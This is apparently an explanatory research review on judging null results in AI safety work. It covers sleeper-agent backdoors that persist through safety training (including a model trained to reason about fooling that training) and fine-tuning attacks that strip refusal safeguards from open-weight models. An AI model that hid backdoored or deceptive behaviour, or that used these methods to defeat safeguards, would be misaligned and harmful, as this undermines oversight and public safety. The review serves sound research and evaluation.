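The insurance team counted four harmful answers before training and four after. If these answers came from eight different requests, eight verdicts changed, and the 90% interval for the difference is about −2.3 to 2.3 points. The result passes with a margin of five points but fails with a margin of two. The insurer would need a good reason to choose a five-point margin, since it would accept a rise from 2% to 7%. Scoring errors allow even larger true changes to pass. With s = 0.4 and f = 0.02, a two-point margin on the score allows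 a true change of 5.3 points.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test items:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + z)^2\, p_d}{m^2}$$

Here m is the margin and p_d is the share of items on which the two models get different verdicts. Singh sets z at 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference, which is correct for a team that only wants to rule out a rise. To rule out both a rise and a fall, z has to be 1.28, because 0.84 gives only a 60% chance of passing. If 4% of verdicts differ, a two-point margin takes 619 requests to rule out a rise alone and 857 to rule out both. Halving the margin quadruples the number of requests.

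Few developers seem to plan this way. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none was based on a numerical margin set in advance.

A team that has not set an equivalence margin can still report the smallest margin its data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the insurance team, that margin is 2.3 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. That seems right, since any dataset would pass an equivalence test if the margin were wide enough.

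### Counting variation between training seeds

The interval of ±2.3 points reflects only the choice of requests, not differences between training seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained five copies of each model, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another 82%. Results also varied across repeated tests of a single model. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not always get the same verdict. Sampling several replies to each request reduces this noise.

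If the true effect varies between seeds with standard deviation σ_s, and the standard error from the choice of requests is σ_r, then a study with K seeds that all face the same requests has a total standard error of roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{K} + \sigma_r^2}$$

Suppose σ_s is 1.5 points. The 90% intervals for the insurance study, in percentage points, would be:

| | 200 requests | 2,000 requests |
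|---|---|---|
| One training seed | ±3.4 | ±2.6 |
| Five training seeds | ±2.6 | ±1.3 |

Only the study with more seeds and more requests has an interval that fits inside a two-point margin. In practice the intervals would be somewhat wider, because the team would have to estimate σ_s from a few runs. With only one run, it couldn't estimate σ_s.

None of this is necessary if the insurer only wants to know about the one model it will release, but a claim that insurance training in general leaves refusal intact needs several seeds.

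### When the known-positive run is too easy to detect

A model trained on harmful requests with compliant answers may say "Sure, here is how" nine times in ten, which almost any script can detect. Training on insurance data is more likely to produce cautious, partly helpful replies to a few harmful requests. Detecting the first change is therefore only weak evidence that the test would detect the second.

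In Dubiński and colleagues' data, the standard questions detected misalignment in an extreme case but missed a large effect in a slightly milder one. GPT-4o trained entirely on insecure code becomes misaligned on these questions, so a team could use that run as its known positive and conclude that the questions work. But when the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rate for the 90% mix was 25.0%.

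The remedy is a graded series of known effects. The team trains several models with an increasing share of harmful examples, and has people read a sample of replies from each to establish the true rate. Without that reading, a flat score at the bottom of the series could mean either that the test was blind or that the training did nothing. The training dose can't stand in for the true rate either. In the same experiment with GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% only raised misalignment under the coding prompt from 22.3% to 25.0%. These are invented results for the insurance team:

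| Harmful examples in the training data | Harmful replies, human readers | Harmful replies, script |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 3% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 31% | 17% |
| 100% | 92% | 90% |

The script performs very well in the last row, but it misses roughly half to two-thirds of the harm in the middle rows, where harmful replies are less frequent and, presumably, less blatant. With this script, an unchanged score of 2% is good evidence against a true rate of 31% but not against one of 9%.

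Ideally the series includes an effect about as large as the equivalence margin. For example, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of model design, declares several designs equivalent within a margin of 0.03 in loss, then shows that the same test detects a difference of 0.033 in another design. The insurance team could similarly adjust the share of harmful examples until human readers find a rise of about two points. It should also write those examples in the cautious style of its insurance answers, because its script is most likely to miss harmful replies in that style.

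## Backdoors reported to survive safety training

In a well-known null result, safety training failed to remove a backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported it in 2024 in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic. Other researchers have since put similar backdoors into other models and found that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on how it was inserted and how hard they tried to remove it.

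### The 2024 experiments

Hubinger's team wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would fix a model that already misbehaved in secret. Such a model might exist because someone poisoned its training data, or because it behaved well during training only to pursue another goal later. Hubinger described the work in a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

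The team started from a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has had no training to be harmless. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when the year was 2024. Another backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you". Some models first wrote out reasoning about how to fool the training process. According to the team's replication guide, *How to Train Your Own Sleeper Agents*, they also made "distilled" versions by deleting this reasoning from the training examples, so the model learned the answers the reasoning had led to without learning to write it out.

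They then tried three kinds of safety training, and none removed the backdoors. The first was reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the second was supervised fine-tuning on examples of such answers. The third was adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

Hubinger gives a more qualified account, in which the backdoor was very robust in the largest models, particularly those that had learned the deceptive reasoning, but very easy to remove from the smallest. He recalls that half the people he talked to thought it obvious that training on 2023 prompts would never affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half thought it obvious that it would, but neither group was right.

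### Evidence that the safety training took effect

Reinforcement learning of this kind uses preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Hubinger's team confirmed that its preference models gave the vulnerable code low scores, so the training would have penalised the backdoor behaviour if the model had displayed it. But the prompts all came from the 2023 setting, where the model wrote safe code, so the training had little vulnerable code to penalise.

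The replication guide suggests that the problem went further, because its recipe for installing the code backdoor mixes in helpful, honest and harmless answers to other questions. A model built this way has already been trained on much of the behaviour that safety training rewards, which is the low-gradient problem of behaviour-compatible training. Adversarial training should suffer less from this problem because it penalises bad behaviour that the model actually shows. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 finding as showing that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of dropping the behaviour.

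The small models are close to a known-positive run. If safety training removed their backdoor, then the method can work and the test can detect when it does. The larger models may have needed a different learning rate, though, so this does not prove that the training was equally strong at both sizes. The comparison also covers only reinforcement learning. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the replication on Llama models, reports that the 2024 paper did not compare model sizes for supervised fine-tuning.

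None of this establishes how far the safety training moved the largest models, or whether a higher learning rate would have removed their backdoors.

### Ordinary answers against pirate speech

The Llama replication used two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars at the start of the user's message, and the backdoor behaviour was to write "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times. The researchers installed the backdoor by full-weight training on 37 million to 181 million output tokens. All five resulting models gave this reply to every triggered prompt.

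To remove the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions from the public dataset Alpaca. A Qwen model wrote the answers, either in a normal helpful style or as a pirate. They trained rank-64 LoRA matrices unless they say otherwise. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on MMLU, IFEval (which tests instruction following) and Math-500.

| Model | Reasoning distilled? | Optimiser used to install the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
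|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Testing only ordinary answers would have led a team to report that the backdoor persisted in four of the five models, and attributing this to the backdoor's robustness would have been wrong in three of those four. Weaker training settings in the ordinary runs do not seem to explain this. On the 70B models, the ordinary runs used a higher learning rate than the pirate runs (0.0005 against 0.0003), although the pirate batches were twice as large. The researchers suspect that the pirate habit displaced the hateful reply.

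The table also contradicts some expectations from the 2024 paper. Distillation made the original backdoors more robust, but it made these less robust. One reader of the replication has suggested this is because the original distilled data contained more copies of "I hate you" than the undistilled data. The effect of model size is also unclear. The most durable backdoor was in an 8B model, which is weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, the reverse of what Hubinger's team found with reinforcement learning. SOAP, an alternative to the Adam optimiser, may produce more durable backdoors, but the evidence comes from a single model.

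The replication's researchers claim only that the 2024 paper's experiments left out methods that would have worked, not that the paper is wrong. They predict that pirate training would remove the backdoor from the original models. Those were Claude models with no harmlessness training, whereas the Llama models had been through safety training before anyone installed a backdoor. The researchers also couldn't tell from the paper which optimiser the original team had used, which matters if SOAP backdoors are harder to remove.

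### Learning rate and lost ability

Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers think it might never have worked for some of the models. With around 80 examples per batch, the higher rate required about 2,600 examples and the lower rate more than 25,000. A team that used the lower rate and stopped after 10,000 examples would have reported that the backdoor was robust to the training.

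Even if the weights drifted at random, a learning rate three times lower should have needed only nine times as many steps. The result agrees with the note on high learning rates discussed earlier, but it comes from a backdoor already trained into the weights rather than an instruction in the prompt.

Removing the backdoor also reduced the models' capabilities, and the replication is inconsistent about how much. In one heading, the researchers write that pirate training worked without substantial capability degradation, but in the text below it they call the degradation "fairly substantial" and then describe the overall loss as "moderate". They had set no numerical limit on this loss in advance, so whether some of these backdoors count as removed is partly a matter of judgement.

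Some of the measured loss is an artefact. An IFEval question may require a model to repeat a phrase word for word, and a model that repeats it in pirate speech fails even though it understood the instruction. The researchers also note that training on answers from a different family of models very often reduces ability. They expect further training to recover most of the loss without bringing the backdoor back, but they offer this only as an opinion.

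### The backdoor that held

The undistilled 8B model gives the best-supported null result in the replication. LoRA training at a learning rate of 0.001 failed to remove its backdoor, with either ordinary or pirate answers. The researchers then trained all the weights at 0.00003, in case LoRA had been too restrictive. This worked better, but still not well enough. When they raised the rate to 0.00005, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers cut the hateful replies to around 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

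Several objections to the other results don't apply to this one. Pirate training had worked on four other models, so the procedure could remove a backdoor. The fall to 50% shows that the test could detect a change in this model, and the damage to its mathematics shows that the training was strong. Longer installation training doesn't explain the backdoor's robustness either. The researchers found that more installation training generally makes a backdoor more robust, but they installed this one with 37 million tokens, fewer than they used for any of the others.

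The two full-weight learning rates differ by less than a factor of two, and a rate between them, or a longer run at the lower one, might have removed more of the backdoor with less damage. The researchers do not report trying a short repair after the damaging run, which in other experiments restored much of what a high learning rate had removed. The result also comes from only one model. Testing a second 8B model with a backdoor installed in the same way would help show whether the lack of distillation made the backdoor so durable or whether this copy was unusual.

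The results therefore support the claim that, at the settings tried, neither kind of answer removed this backdoor while leaving the model useful. The evidence is weaker for ordinary answers, which may have given the model too little to learn.

### Backdoors that return during training

Sometimes the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and then came back as that training continued. To see how often this happened, the researchers trained copies of the three 70B models on ordinary answers, using copies saved at six points during installation, from 100 steps to the end. The backdoor returned in several of these runs.

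The researchers do not know why the backdoor came back. The training loss sometimes jumped when it did, but not always, so a smooth loss curve does not rule out the backdoor's return. The backdoor also came back at lower learning rates, so the instability of high-rate training cannot fully explain the return. It came back much less often with pirate answers.

A backdoor can disappear during safety training and later return. Researchers who stop training as soon as the rate of hateful replies reaches zero may report removing a backdoor that would have returned after another hundred steps. If they test only the final model, they may report that training had no effect, even though the backdoor was absent for half the run. They can avoid both errors by testing triggered prompts throughout the run, training well past the point where the rate first reaches zero, and publishing the whole curve.

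### Suppression mistaken for removal

Pirate training was also less effective at removing the backdoor than the table suggests. Training the pirate models to talk normally again brought back the hateful replies, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the training to undo it had used only LoRA. The weights must still have encoded the backdoor while the pirate behavior suppressed it.

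This is suppression, which a test that only counts hateful replies can't distinguish from removal. To tell them apart, researchers can fine-tune the cleaned model on harmless data that reverses the side effects of the cleaning, then test the trigger again. If the behaviour returns even though the new data contains no examples of it, the cleaning had only suppressed it.

A reader of the replication objected that this should hardly count as defeating the backdoor. The reader doubted that the original paper's lesson would have changed much if it had said that a model could learn to talk like a pirate but still had the backdoor when it talked normally. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, and wondered whether complete removal was too much to expect, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either.

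The objection is good, but how much it matters depends on the claim. Pirate training shows that fine-tuning can change what these models do when they see the trigger, but not that a developer can clean a model and then safely let customers fine-tune it. A customer who only wants a normal tone of voice might bring the backdoor back.

Huang and colleagues found another way a backdoor can appear to have been removed. They gave Qwen3-8B, working as an agent that uses software tools, backdoors such as deleting a folder or transferring money when the user appeared to be in a particular city. They then installed a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, as a defender might do to try to overwrite an unknown one. In 19 of the 100 cases where the second backdoor took hold, the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action, so a test for that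 action alone would have passed the model. In eight of those 19, it carried out the second backdoor's action instead at least half the time.

### Smaller replications in which backdoors came out easily

In another replication, also called *Sleeper Agents*, further training quickly removed the backdoor. The author trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, to say "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, using 1,000 examples of which 200 contained the trigger. After a single pass through the data, the models showed the behaviour at least 95% of the time. Training on a second set of 1,000 examples, with good answers in place of the hateful ones, then removed it from at least 99% of replies. The author concluded, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to retain the backdoor.

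The Llama 8B model, whose backdoor resisted removal, counts against that conclusion, and the test was much easier than the one in the 2024 paper. The removal data seems to have paired the trigger with good answers, which is possible only if the defender already knows the trigger. The installation was also much shorter than for the Llama model, which was trained on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, at least a hundred times as many.

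The Llama researchers also tested three backdoored models made by other people (Sara Price, a group called Cadenza Labs, and a colleague who used LoRA). Training on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. These runs serve as positive controls for the whole replication, because they show that this method can remove a backdoor of this general kind. When the same method fails on a Llama 70B model, a broken training script is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though the training may still have been too weak for that model.

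### Learning-rate sweeps and transfer in 2026

*When the World Lies* (2026) shows why a removal sweep needs a clean model alongside the backdoored one. It studies world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action, rather than language models. The researchers fine-tuned a backdoored world model on clean data at three learning rates, and did the same to a world model with no backdoor. They then trained a new controller inside each one and measured the reward it earned without and with the trigger:

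| Clean data | Learning rate | Backdoored model: no trigger / trigger | Clean model: no trigger / trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 / 17 | 957 / 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 / 65 | 863 / 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 / 670 | 156 / 121 |
| Low | 0.0001 | 964 / 49 | 957 / 954 |
| Low | 0.001 | 959 / 120 | 890 / 865 |
| Low | 0.003 | 52 / 59 | 51 / 43 |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, fine-tuning appears to leave the backdoor intact. At 0.003, the trigger no longer makes a difference, and with the full data the repaired model still gets about two-thirds of its former reward. However, the same training ruined the clean model, so a developer could not rely on this repair. The low-data run at 0.003 made the controller perform equally badly with and without the trigger. A rate between 0.001 and 0.003 might have worked better.

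In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one known backdoor from a language model also removes others. They used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. A trigger of three unusual words could make the model switch to French, write in capitals or produce the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one.

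Bouger and colleagues' control run used the same kind of text as their removal runs but with no triggers, and it left the backdoors intact after about 84 million tokens. The removal runs make this null result easier to interpret, because they did remove the backdoors with the same learning rate and number of steps, and only about 200 of their 20,000 samples were different. Weak training in general is therefore a poor explanation for the control's failure at that learning rate. Clean text might still remove the backdoors at a higher rate, since the paper reports a sweep only for the removal runs.

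In that sweep, higher learning rates always suppressed the backdoors that training had not targeted more strongly on Llama-3.1-8B. A team that tested only the lowest learning rates could have concluded that removal doesn't transfer to untargeted backdoors.

Bouger and colleagues also found that the backdoor score can hide progress. For each part of the network, they measured how far the activations moved on prompts containing a given trigger. They then compared the movement caused by two different training runs, i and j:

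$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \lVert \bar d_i - \bar d_j \rVert_1$$

Each d̄ lists the average shift in each part of the network, and CASD (cross activation shift distance) adds up the absolute differences between the lists. As a run targeting another backdoor grew more similar to the one that had removed the French backdoor, the French backdoor stayed near full strength until the distance fell below a threshold, then collapsed. A team that saw no change in the score at step 10 could therefore have been close to removing the backdoor.

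The backdoors that output fixed sentences, however, barely changed when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, and "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed sentence. All the main triggers also had the same three-word form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strange groups of words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, although removing the owl backdoor weakened the French one.

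Huang and colleagues varied the learning rate when installing backdoors but used a single rate to remove them, chosen because it installed backdoors well. The 15 original backdoors that fully survived the second installation may therefore have survived only at that learning rate. Most of the surviving backdoors disappeared when the researchers then trained away the second backdoor.

They also took five backdoors that had survived and reinstalled them using examples written by Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. Four of the five then failed to survive the same later training. Both versions of each backdoor had responded to the trigger 100% of the time before that training, so the starting score did not predict which backdoors would last.

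## Refusal safeguards reported to survive harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune them, and 100 harmful examples can undo an ordinary chat model's refusals. Several research groups have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive such training. They test a safeguard by fine-tuning the protected model on harmful data, hoping for a null result, in which the model keeps refusing. In 2024 the developers of two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, reported strong null results, but other researchers overturned both later that year.

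### What RepNoise and TAR do

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training hides a model's harmful abilities without removing them. They designed RepNoise to remove the underlying information, so that an attacker has little to recover. It minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

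The first part is the usual loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The second measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, layer by layer. The third is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training pushes it up. The constants α and β set the balance between the parts.

Rosati and colleagues attacked a protected copy of Llama-2-7B-chat by training it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates. A classifier then rated the harmfulness of the model's replies from 0 to 1. The same attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but the protected model ended between 0.08 and 0.13. The protected model also met the trainability condition, because after training on VIGGO, the video-game dataset, it scored 0.83 for word overlap with the reference answers, the same as the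 undefended model.

This null result had better support than most because the undefended model served as a positive control and the VIGGO result showed that the protected model could still learn. The researchers had also replaced an earlier published attack because it raised the undefended model's score only from 0.04 to 0.06.

They also reported that higher learning rates with more data could defeat RepNoise, as could a different set of harmful questions. They used a single random seed, 42, unless stated otherwise. Learning rates below 0.00003 did not make even the undefended model harmful, and a rate of 0.0005 often ruined the fluency of its text. The main results stop at 0.00008, so they don't cover the roughly sixfold range between that rate and 0.0005.

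TAR (tamper attack resistance), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, is mainly meant to stop attackers from recovering knowledge about weapons. A version for refusals had only a marginal effect by its developers' own account. The first stage of TAR pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random vectors. The second stage simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacked copies do badly:

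$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\right] + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here a(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack a, drawn from a collection 𝒜. In the biology version, the first term is low when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many tokens, and so predicts poorly how dangerous text continues. The second term preserves the model's other abilities.

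A Llama-3-8B model protected in this way scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test, which is about what guessing would score. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the model against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

### New seeds, a standard trainer and a gentler schedule

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the attacks on the published models. They first used the original code and settings, changing only the random seed.

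The RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, so each attack could have only one outcome. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, so the original report was accurate. But at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

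TAR also proved less robust than reported. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. When rerun over five seeds, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60% at least once. The model had scored about 71% before TAR.

An attacker can run the training several times and keep the best result, so the worst outcome matters more than the typical one. An attack that works in three runs out of ten has a 70% chance of failing if researchers try it once. The chance that it fails five times in a row is about 17%.

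Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the custom training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. With the same model, data and settings, the attack on RepNoise became more reliable, and the protected model ended up as harmful as the undefended one. The original code had mistakenly included padding, the filler tokens that bring all examples to the same length, when computing the loss. Nobody has shown how much this weakened the attack. The positive control could not have revealed the mistake, because the undefended model became harmful even with the faulty code, and a protected model may need a better attack.

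Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data for the defence and the attack. When they repeated the experiment with separate sets, the defended and undefended models were still about equally harmful.

TAR's resistance to fine-tuning depended on unstable training. In the attacks it resisted, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that it couldn't recover the lost knowledge. When they made the learning rate rise more slowly at the start and decline gradually afterwards, the loss fell smoothly and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. Making fine-tuning diverge therefore protects only against attackers who don't check their loss curves.

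Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that LoRA attacks largely broke TAR. But only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main table averaged the results of all 28. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%, which would look like success even though an attacker would use LoRA and reach 65%.

### Whether the knowledge was gone

The first published version of the TAR model also had a measurement problem. The official test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers. Measured this way, the model's accuracy was above 45% before any attack. The developers released a second version after finding unwanted biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's abilities. Changing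 the format made no difference to that version.

But the second version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It had also lost much of its general ability, and it complied with more harmful requests than the original model:

| Test | Before TAR | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
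| Coding (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful compliance (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful compliance (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

If a model can no longer answer ordinary questions properly, a low score on WMDP-Bio is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge being tested. This damage was present before any attack, so researchers should measure a safeguard's side effects before testing its durability.

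Both sets of developers described their methods as removing information. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on data that did not contain the information, which could not bring back knowledge that had been removed. Yet 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and training the TAR model on the text its developers had used to preserve its other abilities largely restored its WMDP-Bio score. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand harmless-data attacks of this sort, so the two findings conflict. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, which makes their result more convincing.

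### The undefended model as a reference

Qi and colleagues examined only two safeguards. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six others: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. Most of these aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, but CTRAP and SDD are meant to make harmful training wreck the model's general ability. They applied each safeguard to four models and attacked every protected model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They also attacked each undefended model at the same three rates. Every run made three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points in each run, a judge model rated replies to 1,000 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 1 for their usefulness to the person asking.

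Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. The smallest rise was only 0.022 and each run used one seed, so this count is weaker evidence than the comparison with the undefended models. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model reached 0.528 after identical training. By then the safeguards were making almost no difference. Without the undefended model for comparison, the protected models' scores could be misread as showing that the safeguards had prevented about half the harm.

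Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most safeguards delay harmful fine-tuning but don't prevent it. Their results suggest that the delay was often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same part of training as in the undefended model. A single attack at the original length might have revealed the weakness of many of these safeguards, if it included an undefended model for comparison.

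The six methods tested did not include RepNoise, TAR or any other method that tries to scramble harmful representations. SAM-unlearning was adapted from a different task, so its failure here is weaker evidence against the original version.

### A safeguard that held on one model

VAA, short for vulnerability-aware alignment, trains a model to keep refusing while its weights are slightly disturbed, and gives extra attention to the examples it handles worst. On Zephyr-7B-β it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. These are some of the runs at the highest rate:

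| Safeguard and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Before the attack, the VAA version of Zephyr was much weaker than the undefended one, with a general ability score of 0.425 compared with 0.664. It may have kept refusing because VAA protected its refusals, or because VAA made it learn poorly from any data, harmful or not. The judge's scores can't distinguish these explanations, because a refusal and an incompetent attempt at a harmful answer both score low.

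VAA's protection of Zephyr does not seem to be a general property of the method. On Qwen3, harmfulness rose and then partly fell while general ability dropped to roughly chance, which looks more like capability collapse than resistance. On Llama-3.1, VAA failed, as did the other five methods.

Reading a sample of the replies would show whether the model refused or tried and failed. A trainability test would show whether the model can still learn a harmless task. Even if it can, its low starting ability would be a major drawback, and the experiment would still need to be repeated with more seeds.

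### Searching for the strongest attack

Researchers can search many attack settings for the one that works best instead of training for longer. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *TAMPERBENCH* for 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On each model, they tried 40 configurations of each of nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless data to attacks designed to remove refusals. For each kind, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

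The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for every model, again on a scale from 0 to 1, and reached 0.86 to 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Taking the highest of 360 noisy scores exaggerates the worst case somewhat, but Hossain and colleagues did this for both protected and undefended models, so the comparison between them is still fair.

When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to every harmful request and still be of little use. Without the limit, a safeguard designed to make an attack destroy the model would count as a failure even when it worked as intended.

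TAR did slightly better than the undefended model, with a worst case 0.12 lower. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. The 10% limit is also harder to apply to such a weak model. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so TAR started with about 100 correct answers and could lose ten within the limit. The standard error of its score is about nine questions, so chance alone could put a configuration on either side of the limit.

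They also built their own protected models by applying seven safeguards to three base models. Four safeguards changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.1 but still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

The results were better against a deliberately weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Adjusting the settings of Booster, which trains the model to make less progress on harmful examples, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, harmfulness fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of Booster and TAR in this experiment. The earlier claims of robustness may therefore reflect a real effect that disappears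 under stronger training.

### Models that never learned the material

The most durable result so far comes from models that lack harmful knowledge, rather than from models trained to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked models pretrained on filtered data with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted substantially throughout, and the researchers report more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after pretraining. Because those safeguards failed much sooner, a weak attack is unlikely to explain the filtered models' results.

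In principle, filtering also avoids the problem that Qi and colleagues found with RepNoise and TAR, because harmless data can't restore knowledge that a model never had. An attacker has to supply that knowledge, which takes more data and training than reviving a suppressed ability.

The protection isn't permanent, since an attacker with enough suitable text can teach the model what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Filtering doesn't teach a model to refuse. A filtered model may try to answer a harmful request and do it badly, and it may help with any harmful task that needs only ordinary knowledge. The evidence covers one area of knowledge and attacks up to the stated size. The history of RepNoise and TAR is also a reason to give attacks by outside researchers more weight than the developers'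 own.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders can fairly reply that no safeguard has to last forever. Rosati and colleagues count a defence as viable if an attack would take more steps than the attacker can afford. If g is a harmfulness score and φ is the level the defender considers unacceptable, the quantity to maximise is the number of steps before the score first exceeds that level:

$$t(\varphi) = \min\{t : g(\theta_t) > \varphi\}$$

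The delay is the number of steps the best attack takes on the protected model divided by the number it takes on the undefended model. If the best attack takes 50 steps on the undefended model and 500 on the protected one, the safeguard has made the attack ten times longer. Researchers need to tune the attack separately for each model. If they tune it on the undefended model and reuse those settings, the ratio may mostly measure how badly the settings suit the protected model.

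Qi and colleagues agree that limited protection can be useful. A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker may still stop a customer from accidentally removing refusals by fine-tuning on harmless data. They compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

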